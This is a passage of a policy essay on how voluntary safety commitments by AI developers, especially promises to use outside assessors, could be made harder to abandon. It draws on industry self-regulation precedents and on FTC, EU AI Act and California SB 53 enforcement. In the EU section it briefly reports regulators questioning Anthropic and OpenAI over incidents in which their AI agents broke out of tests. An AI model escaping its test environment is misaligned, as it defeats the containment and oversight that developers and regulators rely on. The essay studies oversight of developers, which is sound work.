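Publicity alone won't stop a company from leaving if a bad report would hurt it more than a week of awkward headlines. The company can fill in an exit notice honestly and still be better off. A commitment can attach other consequences to leaving, but its drafters first have to decide what counts as leaving.

### Three ways to leave

An announced exit, like EFF's from GNI, is the easiest to penalise because everyone knows who left and when. A company that quietly rewrites its promise stays on every list of participants and can still advertise that it takes part. A lapse has no clear date, because a late assessment becomes a lapse when work on it stops, and outsiders rarely know when that happens.

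Membership bodies catch many lapses because members pay annual dues. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, publishes a list of lapsed members, and FSC (2025) gives the possible reasons, including written resignation and unpaid dues. AI companies pay no dues for the commitments they sign. Each signatory could instead confirm in writing, by a fixed date every year, that it still takes part and who its assessor is. If it has not done so within 30 days of that date, a public list would show it as lapsed. The list should give the reason for each company's lapse, since a company that forgot a form has done less harm than one that cancelled its assessor.

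### How often companies weaken their frameworks unannounced

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures quiet changes to AI developers' safety frameworks. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version he could find of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit, along with any explanations the developers wrote for their revisions. Seven of the twelve had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

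For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or newly added it. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company would disclose or what would follow. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about the change. Some accounts identified the change clearly. Others mentioned only the general subject, for example by reporting that safeguard requirements were now less prescriptive without saying which ones. Others omitted the change entirely.

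Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revisions, and those revisions contained 392 material changes. The developers clearly identified 140 of them (36%), partially indicated 134 (34%) and omitted 118 (30%). The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

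One of the changes missing from OpenAI's 12-item list of revisions concerned outside assessment. The company's first framework promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but the next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Google DeepMind had used AI doubling the pace of research as an example in defining one danger threshold. It deleted the doubling figure, then announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

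Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, a better record than any other developer's. But it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, which made 86 material changes. Anthropic's account of the changes left 58 of them unclear or unmentioned, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. A patient reader can still find these changes by comparing the versions online.

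Zhu's figures rely on Anthropic's Claude models, which did both the first round of coding and the repeat checks. Zhu reviewed hundreds of the results, but no second person coded the documents independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account was clear or only partial, so the 30% figure for changes that developers omitted altogether is more reliable than the 64% figure for changes that they did not clearly identify. Zhu also had no comparison with other industries, and he does not infer that anyone hid changes on purpose. The people who write a list of changes may simply be more eager to describe what they added.

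A marked-up copy solves much of the problem. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its two written summaries missed two of them. Important edits can still be hard to find among minor ones, so Zhu wants developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California and the EU already require developers to explain their revisions, but developers can do so without listing every change.

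Drafters could treat any weakening of a company's commitments as a partial withdrawal. The company would announce the change 60 days before it took effect, and the old text would still govern any assessment already under way. Otherwise, a company that expects its assessor to report a crossed threshold could raise the threshold first.

### The retreat from pause pledges

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once pledged to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous to handle, whatever their rivals did. All four have since weakened or abandoned those pledges, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June. One of the reviewers who graded the companies called this a "moving goalpost".

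Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. They reason that a company that stops alone gives up its lead while less careful rivals carry on, and the world may be no safer. That may well be right, but it was just as true when the companies made their original pledges, and they could have included the condition then. The company also usually decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to matter.

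In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. All three wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would settle disagreements.

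The institute asked Anthropic to reverse its change. The institute's grades put little pressure on the company to do so, because they average many subjects. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place, and Meta rose from D to D+, though OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Customers who saw only the overall grades would not have learned that all four had retreated.

### Whether expulsion improves a scheme

The American chemical makers' trade association ran a voluntary scheme for years without expelling anyone, and one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association created the scheme, called Responsible Care, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. From 1989 every member had to adopt it. It included more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

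King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories have filed with the government since 1987, covering about 3,600 plants and 1,500 firms up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies whose plants were dirtier than their peers' were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved no faster than non-members. Some calculations showed them improving more slowly, but King and Lenox did not press this result because it disappeared when they allowed for permanent differences between firms. They concluded that without penalties, poor performers could join for the reputation and then do little.

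King and Lenox acknowledge the study's limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier. The whole industry nearly halved its toxic emissions over the period, and the programme may have helped in ways that emissions data don't capture. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes interviews at 16 participating firms, all of which had begun checking the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals.

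Lenox and Nash then compared four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile and paper industries. In at least one programme, dirtier firms were more likely to join, and in another, cleaner firms were. Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the less successful ones had not. This suggests that expelling members helps keep polluters out, but the comparison covers only four programmes, and Lenox presents the explanation as speculation. Programmes that expel members may also be strict in other ways that keep polluters out.

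Nash's account of chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and resell, gives one reason why some schemes can be strict. The distributors' association ended three memberships in 1995 because the companies refused to have their policies checked, and later ended nine more when companies refused on-site audits. The distributors had voted for those audits because the big chemical makers that supplied them were already demanding inspections, and one shared audit was less trouble than a separate one for each supplier. Leaving the association therefore did not free a distributor from scrutiny. But the association kept the names of the companies it removed secret, so customers could not use the information.

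Lenox points out that a company can avoid expulsion by leaving first. Some chemical makers reportedly resigned when the association pressed them to improve. An AI company that wants to abandon an assessment would hardly mind being expelled from the commitment that requires it, unless others cared about the expulsion.

### What three schemes could take away

#### Palm oil buyers

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies palm oil plantations that meet its environmental rules. The Malaysian producer IOI helped found it in 2004 and later sat on its executive board. In April 2015 the campaign group Aidenvironment complained that IOI's subsidiaries in Indonesia had illegally cleared rainforest and planted on peatland. IOI admitted clearing peatland but denied planting oil palms on it. The RSPO's complaints panel found breaches of its rules, and the RSPO announced that it was suspending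 the whole group's certificates from 1 April 2016 (RSPO, 2016).

Nestlé, Unilever, Mars and Kellogg stopped buying from IOI after the RSPO suspended it, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Palm plantations shaken by the green body they helped create* (2016). Shares in IOI's listed company fell 11%, and analysts expected the suspension to cut its annual profit by about 7%. IOI challenged the decision in Zurich, where the RSPO has its legal seat. Swiss law gives members of an association one month to challenge its decisions, and the two sides must first try to settle before a justice of the peace, according to the Malaysian Palm Oil Board. After criticism from customers and activists, IOI dropped the case and promised to adopt a stricter standard.

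The RSPO restored the certificates on 8 August, four months after suspending them. According to RSPO's *Update on the status of IOI Group's certification* (2016), IOI still had to file quarterly reports and accept two rounds of independent on-site checks, and the RSPO could suspend IOI again if the checks went badly. Being able to return quickly under these conditions gave IOI a reason to fix the problem.

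The RSPO also tried to protect IOI's customers. They could still buy oil as certified if IOI had produced it before the suspension, and IOI could fill its contracts with certified oil from competitors (RSPO, *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification*, 2016). An AI scheme would need similar rules, because a hospital that has built its records system on a suspended company's model can't replace it right away. The company could keep serving that model to existing customers but lose the right to advertise any new one as assessed.

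The suspension worked because large Western buyers had made the certificate a condition of purchase. India and China, which together bought about 30% of the world's palm oil imports, did not require it. If IOI had sold mainly to those countries, it might have ignored the suspension.

It also mattered who decided the complaint. When Aidenvironment first complained about IOI, six years before the suspension, the RSPO's own board decided complaints, and plantation companies dominated it. In 2013 the members voted for a more independent panel, which made the decision against IOI.

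#### Membership of a drug industry club

The drug company Novo Nordisk had much less to lose. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) suspended it for two years in March 2023, the eighth suspension in 40 years, according to ABPI (2023). The industry's appeal board thought that LinkedIn courses the company had paid for amounted to a disguised campaign for its weight-loss drug Saxenda (quoted in Fierce Pharma, *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group*, 2025).

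When it was suspended, Novo Nordisk lost its place on the association's board and committees and its access to briefings. It could still sell medicines, but it had to keep following the industry's code and accept more audits. While those audits were under way, the authority that enforces the code reprimanded it for failing to disclose almost £8m in payments to the health sector. Novo Nordisk had found the payments in its own compliance review and admitted them, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m*. The authority could not have issued that reprimand if the suspension had also freed the company from the code.

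In April 2024 the ABPI's board was still unhappy with Novo Nordisk's culture and speed. It questioned whether the company's global management had taken the suspension seriously enough, according to the enforcing authority, PMCPA (2025). They may not have, since losing some committee seats in London is a small matter for a multinational. The ABPI restored the membership in March 2025, satisfied that the company had made "clear, significant, and sustained improvements" (ABPI, 2025). The audits are confidential, so outsiders have to trust the board's judgement.

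#### A climate alliance with nothing to take

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with United Nations backing, asked banks to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Banks began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reported that some American lawmakers alleged membership broke antitrust rules. The departures started in the United States and spread to Canada, according to ESG Dive (2025). The British banks HSBC and Barclays had left by August 2025, and none of the banks that left paid a penalty.

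The remaining members voted to lower the alliance's requirements, but banks kept leaving. The Dutch bank Triodos, one of the keener members, left in April 2025 in protest at the vote, as its chief economist explained in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* (Stegeman, 2025). On 3 October the members voted to close the alliance. Its guidance for banks stays online, but no bank has to follow it, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025).

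A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. When it resumed in October, it no longer asked members to aim for net-zero emissions by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

An exit fee might not have saved the banking alliance. Political pressure made staying harder, and a fee that competitors imposed on one another would have given lawmakers another antitrust argument. AI companies face the same legal risk, so an independent body should hold any penalty money and apply the rules. The Triodos case also shows that a flat penalty can penalize the wrong company, so a signatory should be able to leave without paying if the others vote to weaken the commitment.

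### Duties that continue after a company leaves

A scheme can require members to keep some of their promises after they leave. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework does this for companies that receive personal data from Europe. A company can leave at any time, but it must notify the US Department of Commerce in advance and say what it will do with the data it received as a member. If it keeps the data instead of returning or deleting it, it must keep protecting it, either by following the framework's principles and confirming this to the department every year or by using another method that European law accepts. It must also stop telling customers that it takes part.

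A company that ends its membership must still protect the data it has already received, because it got that data by promising to protect it and the people the data describes remain exposed. Leaving releases the company only from promises about data it has yet to receive.

An AI commitment could tie a company's duties to assessments and models in the same way. If the company left in the middle of an assessment, the assessor could still finish it, or at least publish its findings so far. The company would keep the relevant records for a few years and remain open to arbitration over anything it did before leaving. If it had advertised a model as independently assessed, it would have to tell customers about any later correction to the assessment. It could still release its next model without an assessor.

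These duties need to be in the assessment contract, which still binds a company that has withdrawn. They are also harder to carry out than a duty to delete data, because an assessor can't finish its tests on a model it can no longer reach. The right to publish unfinished work is more dependable, since the assessor already has that work.

### What it takes to make staying cheaper

A made-up example shows how much these measures could change a company's decision. Suppose a company has promised not to release its model until an assessment report comes out in three weeks. Each week of waiting costs it $30m in profit, or $90m in total. There is also a 30% chance that the report will contain a finding that drives away customers worth $200m, an expected loss of $60m. The expected cost of staying is therefore $150m. If leaving costs only $20m, mostly from bad press, the company would expect to save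 $130m by leaving.

A drafter can lower the cost of staying or raise the cost of leaving. The table starts with a $25m deposit that the company forfeits if it withdraws, and then covers other measures, alone and in combination.

| Measure | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Saved by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150m | $20m | $130m |
| A $25m deposit | $150m | $45m | $105m |
| Buyers worth $50m in profit can cancel if it leaves | $150m | $70m | $80m |
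| Earlier testing, so the launch waits one week | $90m | $20m | $70m |
| The assessor publishes its findings even if the company leaves | $150m | $80m | $70m |
| Earlier testing and guaranteed publication | $90m | $80m | $10m |
| Earlier testing, guaranteed publication and the deposit | $90m | $105m | Nothing; leaving costs $15m more |

No single measure closes the gap. Earlier testing narrows it as much as any other measure, and it penalises nobody. Guaranteed publication narrows it equally, because the company would still face the 30% risk after leaving, which adds the $60m to the cost of leaving.

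The measures differ more when the company has already seen a bad draft. If it now thinks the chance of a damaging report is 90%, then with no measures, staying costs $270m ($90m for the delay and $180m in expected losses), while leaving still costs $20m. A $25m deposit does little to offset the $250m saved by leaving. With the last combination in the table, the bad news costs the company the same whether it stays or leaves. Staying costs $210m and leaving costs $225m, so leaving still costs $15m more.

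In practice, some customers who have to wait a few weeks will still buy, so the delay may cost less than $30m a week. If the $200m is the cost of repairs that the commitment requires, rather than of lost customers, guaranteed publication won't stop a company from leaving to avoid the repairs. It also does little if the company leaves on the second day, when the assessor has nothing to publish. The deposit and the buyers' cancellation rights matter most at that stage.

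### Whether penalties put companies off joining

The obvious objection is that companies will not sign a commitment that penalizes them for leaving, and the palm oil industry offers some support for this. After the RSPO suspended IOI, the plantation company Felda gave up the certificates for all 58 of its mills, saying it needed to clean up its supply chain before applying again. The penalty may have frightened Felda away, or it may have made Felda stop claiming a standard it did not meet.

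On the other hand, neither arbitration under the Bangladesh agreement nor SBTi's labels drove most companies away. The banking alliance had no penalty for leaving and attracted plenty of members, but many left once membership became awkward. These cases don't prove what AI companies would do, because no one has offered them a commitment with a real penalty for leaving.

The figures above suggest which companies would not sign. With every measure in the last row in force, a company that wants to leave pays $90m to stay instead of the $20m it would have paid to leave without them, so the rules cost it $70m. A company that expects to want to leave one assessment in 20 would expect the rules to cost it $3.5m per assessment, while one that expects to want to leave 12 in 20 would expect them to cost $42m. If being able to advertise the commitment is worth $10m per assessment, only the first company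 signs.

Keeping the second company out is partly the aim, since its signature would have misled customers. In Lenox and Nash's comparison, too, the programmes with a record of expulsions were the ones that avoided attracting polluters. But a trade association with hundreds of members can lose a few without much harm. The White House accord has six signatories, and if a leading developer stayed out, perhaps nobody outside the company would examine its models. Drafters have to weigh a more trustworthy list of signatories against the risk that the company they may most need to watch goes unexamined.

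They can reduce that loss by making the penalties predictable. A company could sign for two years at a time and leave without penalty at the end of a term, provided it had no assessment under way. It could also leave without penalty if a new law made its promise illegal to keep. The deposit could start small and grow as the company got used to the process. A company is more likely to accept a penalty if it knows how to recover from it, which makes IOI's return after four months a useful precedent.

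## Outside enforcement of a voluntary promise

A company can forfeit a deposit only if it agreed to put one down. Regulators, insurers and large customers can penalise it without its agreement, but each needs specific grounds. In the United States, a false or broken promise to customers may be sufficient grounds.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and customers can't sue under it themselves. Under the FTC's policy statement (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC's examples include failing to perform promised services, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

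Suppose a developer advertises that an outside assessor tests every major model for 20 business days before release, then launches one after five days of testing. The claim is false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and some customers would have chosen another model had they known. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the developer had advertised that it "works with outside experts as appropriate", because the phrase contains no number or date and the company could maintain that even a brief consultation was appropriate. The FTC also generally ignores puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary customers don't take seriously.

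The "should" in the White House accord has the same weakness. A pledge may also fail the materiality test. If a company signed it at a summit and never mentioned it to customers, the FTC would struggle to show that it affected what anyone bought. Drafters could fix both problems by making each signatory repeat the promise in its sales terms, with the dates and numbers.

A company may also reply that it made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind. The FTC has dealt with this in privacy cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. In 2004 it settled FTC charges and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Applied to AI assessments, the same principle would let a company change its promise for the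 next model but not for one it had already sold as independently assessed.

The easiest cases involve a claim that anyone can check against a list. In January 2014 twelve companies settled FTC charges that they had claimed to belong to the Safe Harbor, the predecessor of the Privacy Shield, after letting their membership lapse. The FTC did not need to investigate how they had treated anyone's data. A dated public list of AI assessments would make it just as easy to prove that a company had falsely claimed to have had one.

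Section 5 is weaker on penalties. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order for the company to stop, and it can seek fines only if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI tool for writing customer reviews, because it thought the order put an undue burden on AI innovation.

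### What the FTC has asked AI companies

The FTC has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The agency confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The demands also cover safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials, and the FTC planned to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

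The marketing materials are the most relevant item for anyone drafting a commitment, because a deception case needs a claim to compare with the facts. The request for them suggests that the FTC wants to know what the companies told customers about safety as well as what went wrong. But a subpoena is not an accusation, and the FTC has not publicly charged either company. The reports also don't mention promises about outside assessors, so the inquiry does not yet show whether the FTC would treat a cancelled assessment as deception.

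The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House task force that is setting deadlines under the accord. He would learn of a missed deadline early, but he might be reluctant to prosecute companies for breaking a promise his colleagues negotiated.

State governments offer customers a second route to enforcement. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, Engadget reported. Many of these laws resemble section 5 but allow fines for a first offence.

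### Referring a refusal to the regulator

A voluntary scheme can refer companies that won't cooperate to the FTC. The American advertising industry has done this through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which it set up in 1971. Competitors bring most of the complaints. NAD asks the advertiser for evidence, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and publishes its decision with any changes it recommends. It can't fine anyone. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to follow the decision, NAD announces the refusal and refers the case to the FTC.

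BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs NAD, reports compliance of about 95%, but this figure mostly reflects advertisers' promises to follow decisions rather than later checks on their advertising. The FTC doesn't have to act on a referral, but its staff often contact the advertiser, and some advertisers have then returned to NAD and taken part.

NAD has already judged claims about AI. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple drop or change the words "Available Now" in advertising for its Apple Intelligence features, some of which Apple had not yet released. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it. NAD could settle the matter without judging the quality of the features.

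An AI scheme could copy NAD's referrals to the FTC. If a signatory cancelled an assessment and would not explain why, the scheme would publish the refusal and send the FTC the log, the promise and any advertisement that mentioned the promise. NAD's fast track, for cases with a single simple issue, takes 20 business days. That would be too slow to stop a launch, but quick enough to correct the advertising while the model was still on sale.

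### The EU's code of practice

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the code is backed by a law, the AI Act. The Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to do so. The code sets out one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, it adds no obligations of its own, so a company that breaks the code can be punished only if it has also broken the Act.

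#### What signatories promise assessors

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has much more detailed terms on assessors than any of the joint commitments. In addition to the company's own staff, outside assessors must test a model for systemic risks, with two exceptions.

One exception covers a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that went on sale before the code appeared in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it. This exception won't cover a company's most powerful model yet, but it could exempt many smaller ones.

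The other exception applies if the company can't find a qualified assessor. It must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Specialists are scarce, so some companies will search in good faith and find no one. But a company could also make its search fail by offering terms that no good assessor would accept.

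Assessors should get adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time, not as a minimum. The company must also help to fix software faults that could make a model look less capable than it is. It can't store or analyse the assessor's tests without permission.

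Signatories also promise to give a separate group of assessors free access after release, and must not retaliate against them for publishing findings, provided the assessors follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. A company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. By contrast, the approval clause in OpenAI's published contract excerpts has no time limit. The 30-business-day limit protects only assessors who work after release, so those who test a model beforehand still depend on their contracts.

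#### What the regulator sees

Before putting a model on the market, the company must write a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act on these models. The report has to describe the access and resources outside assessors got and why the company chose those assessors, or justify having none. It also includes the assessors' own reports where confidentiality allows. Assessors can instead send their account of the access directly to the AI Office, so a company that cut an assessment short would risk the regulator learning of it from the assessor.

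The report is due by the time of release. A company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately submit an interim version explaining why the risk is acceptable. This resembles the American extension for late accounts, except that the regulator gets the most important part on time.

The code also requires a company that updates its safety framework to write a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, the company must also record any failures to follow its framework.

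Outsiders learn much less, because a company publishes summaries of its framework and reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues do not provide for a referee in disputes between a company and its assessor, or for public notice when an assessment ends early.

#### Signing, declining and leaving

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, are not on the list, and neither are the big Chinese developers.

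Amazon and Microsoft did the reverse, signing the European code but not the accord. Legal backing evidently does not deter every company, perhaps because the AI Act applies to them whether or not they sign, and the code makes the Act easier to comply with.

A company that declines to sign the code must prove its compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may also face more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. Signatories can leave at any time. They lose the simpler way of showing compliance, but their duties under the Act continue.

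#### The Commission's powers

The Commission gave signatories a year to adjust and treated those that fell short early on as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

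The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and several of them address the problems that assessors face:

- The Commission sets a deadline for access and can ask for as much as the company's own employees have, including the model's weights.
- It can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.
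- It can appoint outside experts to test for it, after checking their business ties with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months.
- In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act.

If the Commission is concerned about a serious risk and the company offers to fix it, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding and end the inquiry. It can reopen the case if the company breaks that commitment. An assessor's unresolved finding could lead to this kind of settlement.

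The company gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

#### The first inquiries

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that one set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to the certification firm Nemko Digital, the Commission asked what access outside evaluators got and how companies followed up on their recommendations. No voluntary commitment obliges a company to answer these questions.

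In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though this could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts reject the official's view, the Commission may have little power over the period in which most outside assessments take place.

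### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, can make a company's own written promises legally binding. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover how it uses outside assessors. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

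SB 53 requires a company to report on outside evaluators' involvement when it releases a model, but does not require it to use any. The company can redact trade secrets and security details from the report, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Violations include failing to publish a framework or to follow it. If a company's framework promises an outside review before each major release, skipping one could lead to a penalty even if no customer read the promise. Materially false statements about compliance are also illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

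The penalty is small for a developer with billions in revenue, and a company can avoid it by weakening its framework first. The company would have to publish the change and a justification, but the attorney general can't reject a poor justification. The penalty also gives company lawyers a reason to remove specific promises.

SB 53's future is less certain than the European law's. In December 2025, an executive order directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal SB 53; only a court, Congress or California could remove it. The law was still in force in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, and California added its registry of evaluators in September 2026.

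The five questions used earlier to compare the voluntary commitments show how much the two laws leave to the assessment contract.

| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a deadline? | For the company's report, but not the assessor's | For the company's report and for framework changes |
| What access does the assessor get? | "Adequate" access, with examples | No terms |
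| Who settles a dispute? | The Commission, on whether the company obeyed the Act | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| What must the company publish? | Summaries, where necessary | Its framework, changes to it and release reports |
| What follows withdrawal? | The AI Act still applies | A company can rewrite its framework but can't opt out of the law |

### Insurers and buyers: the nuclear industry

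American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

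INPO keeps the grades secret from the public but shares them among the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses those with poor grades but does not always change how they run their plants. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board criticising its recovery plans, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book on INPO that its influence depended partly on the regulator standing behind it.

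Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns, applies pressure between such crises. It expects the companies it insures to belong to INPO, and INPO's grades affect their premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore have to find cover elsewhere for plants worth billions of dollars. The insurer is a mutual, so its policyholders own it and share its losses. Federal law adds to their shared interest in safety, since every reactor owner may have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor after a serious accident at another owner's plant.

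Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and plants had commercial reasons to run without interruption. INPO's reviews can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had caught. Acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

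AI insurers could do the same by charging less for a model with a completed assessment and requiring notice if an assessment ended early. They have far less experience to base prices on than nuclear insurers do, because serious AI accidents are new and models change every few months. Some may prefer to avoid the risk, and since January 2026 standard policy wording has been available that lets American insurers exclude harm from generative AI. A developer with enough cash might also go without insurance, which a reactor owner can't do.

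Large customers may be able to enforce a promise more quickly. Chemical makers pushed distributors into shared audits by each demanding their own inspections, and a group of banks or hospitals could do the same with AI developers. Their purchase contracts could require the supplier to tell them within five days if an assessment of the model ends early, and let them cancel without a fee. A customer would also have a legal claim if the supplier concealed the early ending.

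INPO's secrecy would be a poor fit for AI assessments, because electricity customers could also rely on a government inspector, while AI customers would often have only the secret grades. Nuclear companies also rarely compete for the same customers, so they can show one another their plants more freely than AI developers can show one another their models.

### Britain's press: the penalty nobody used

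Britain tried to make a voluntary scheme harder to refuse by having non-members pay more in court. Newspapers had run the Press Complaints Commission since 1991, with voluntary funding from publishers. The commission could tell a paper to print a ruling against itself but couldn't impose fines. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, which owned two national dailies, the *Daily Express* and the *Daily Star*, stopped paying. The commission then stopped handling complaints about the publisher's papers, so their readers lost a cheap way to complain while the publisher saved its fee.

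Later that year the public learned that the *News of the World*, owned by another publisher, had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's voicemail. A public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson proposed a new independent regulator, still voluntary, with strong legal incentives to join. Parliament put one such incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. A publisher that had not joined an approved regulator could have had to pay both sides' legal costs in a libel or privacy case even if it won. A member would usually not have had to pay its opponent's costs if the opponent had refused the regulator's cheap arbitration.

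The penalty needed an approved regulator and a minister willing to bring it into force. Most national newspapers set up their own body, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, in 2014 and refused to seek approval for it. In 2016 the official panel approved a different regulator, Impress, which had attracted mainly small and local publishers. Most of Impress's money came from a charity linked to the family of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*, and newspapers cited this funding to question the regulator's independence.

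Section 40 would by then have penalised almost the whole national press, including papers that had published the truth and won in court. Successive ministers left it unused. The government announced in 2018 that it would repeal the section, and Parliament did so in the Media Act 2024.

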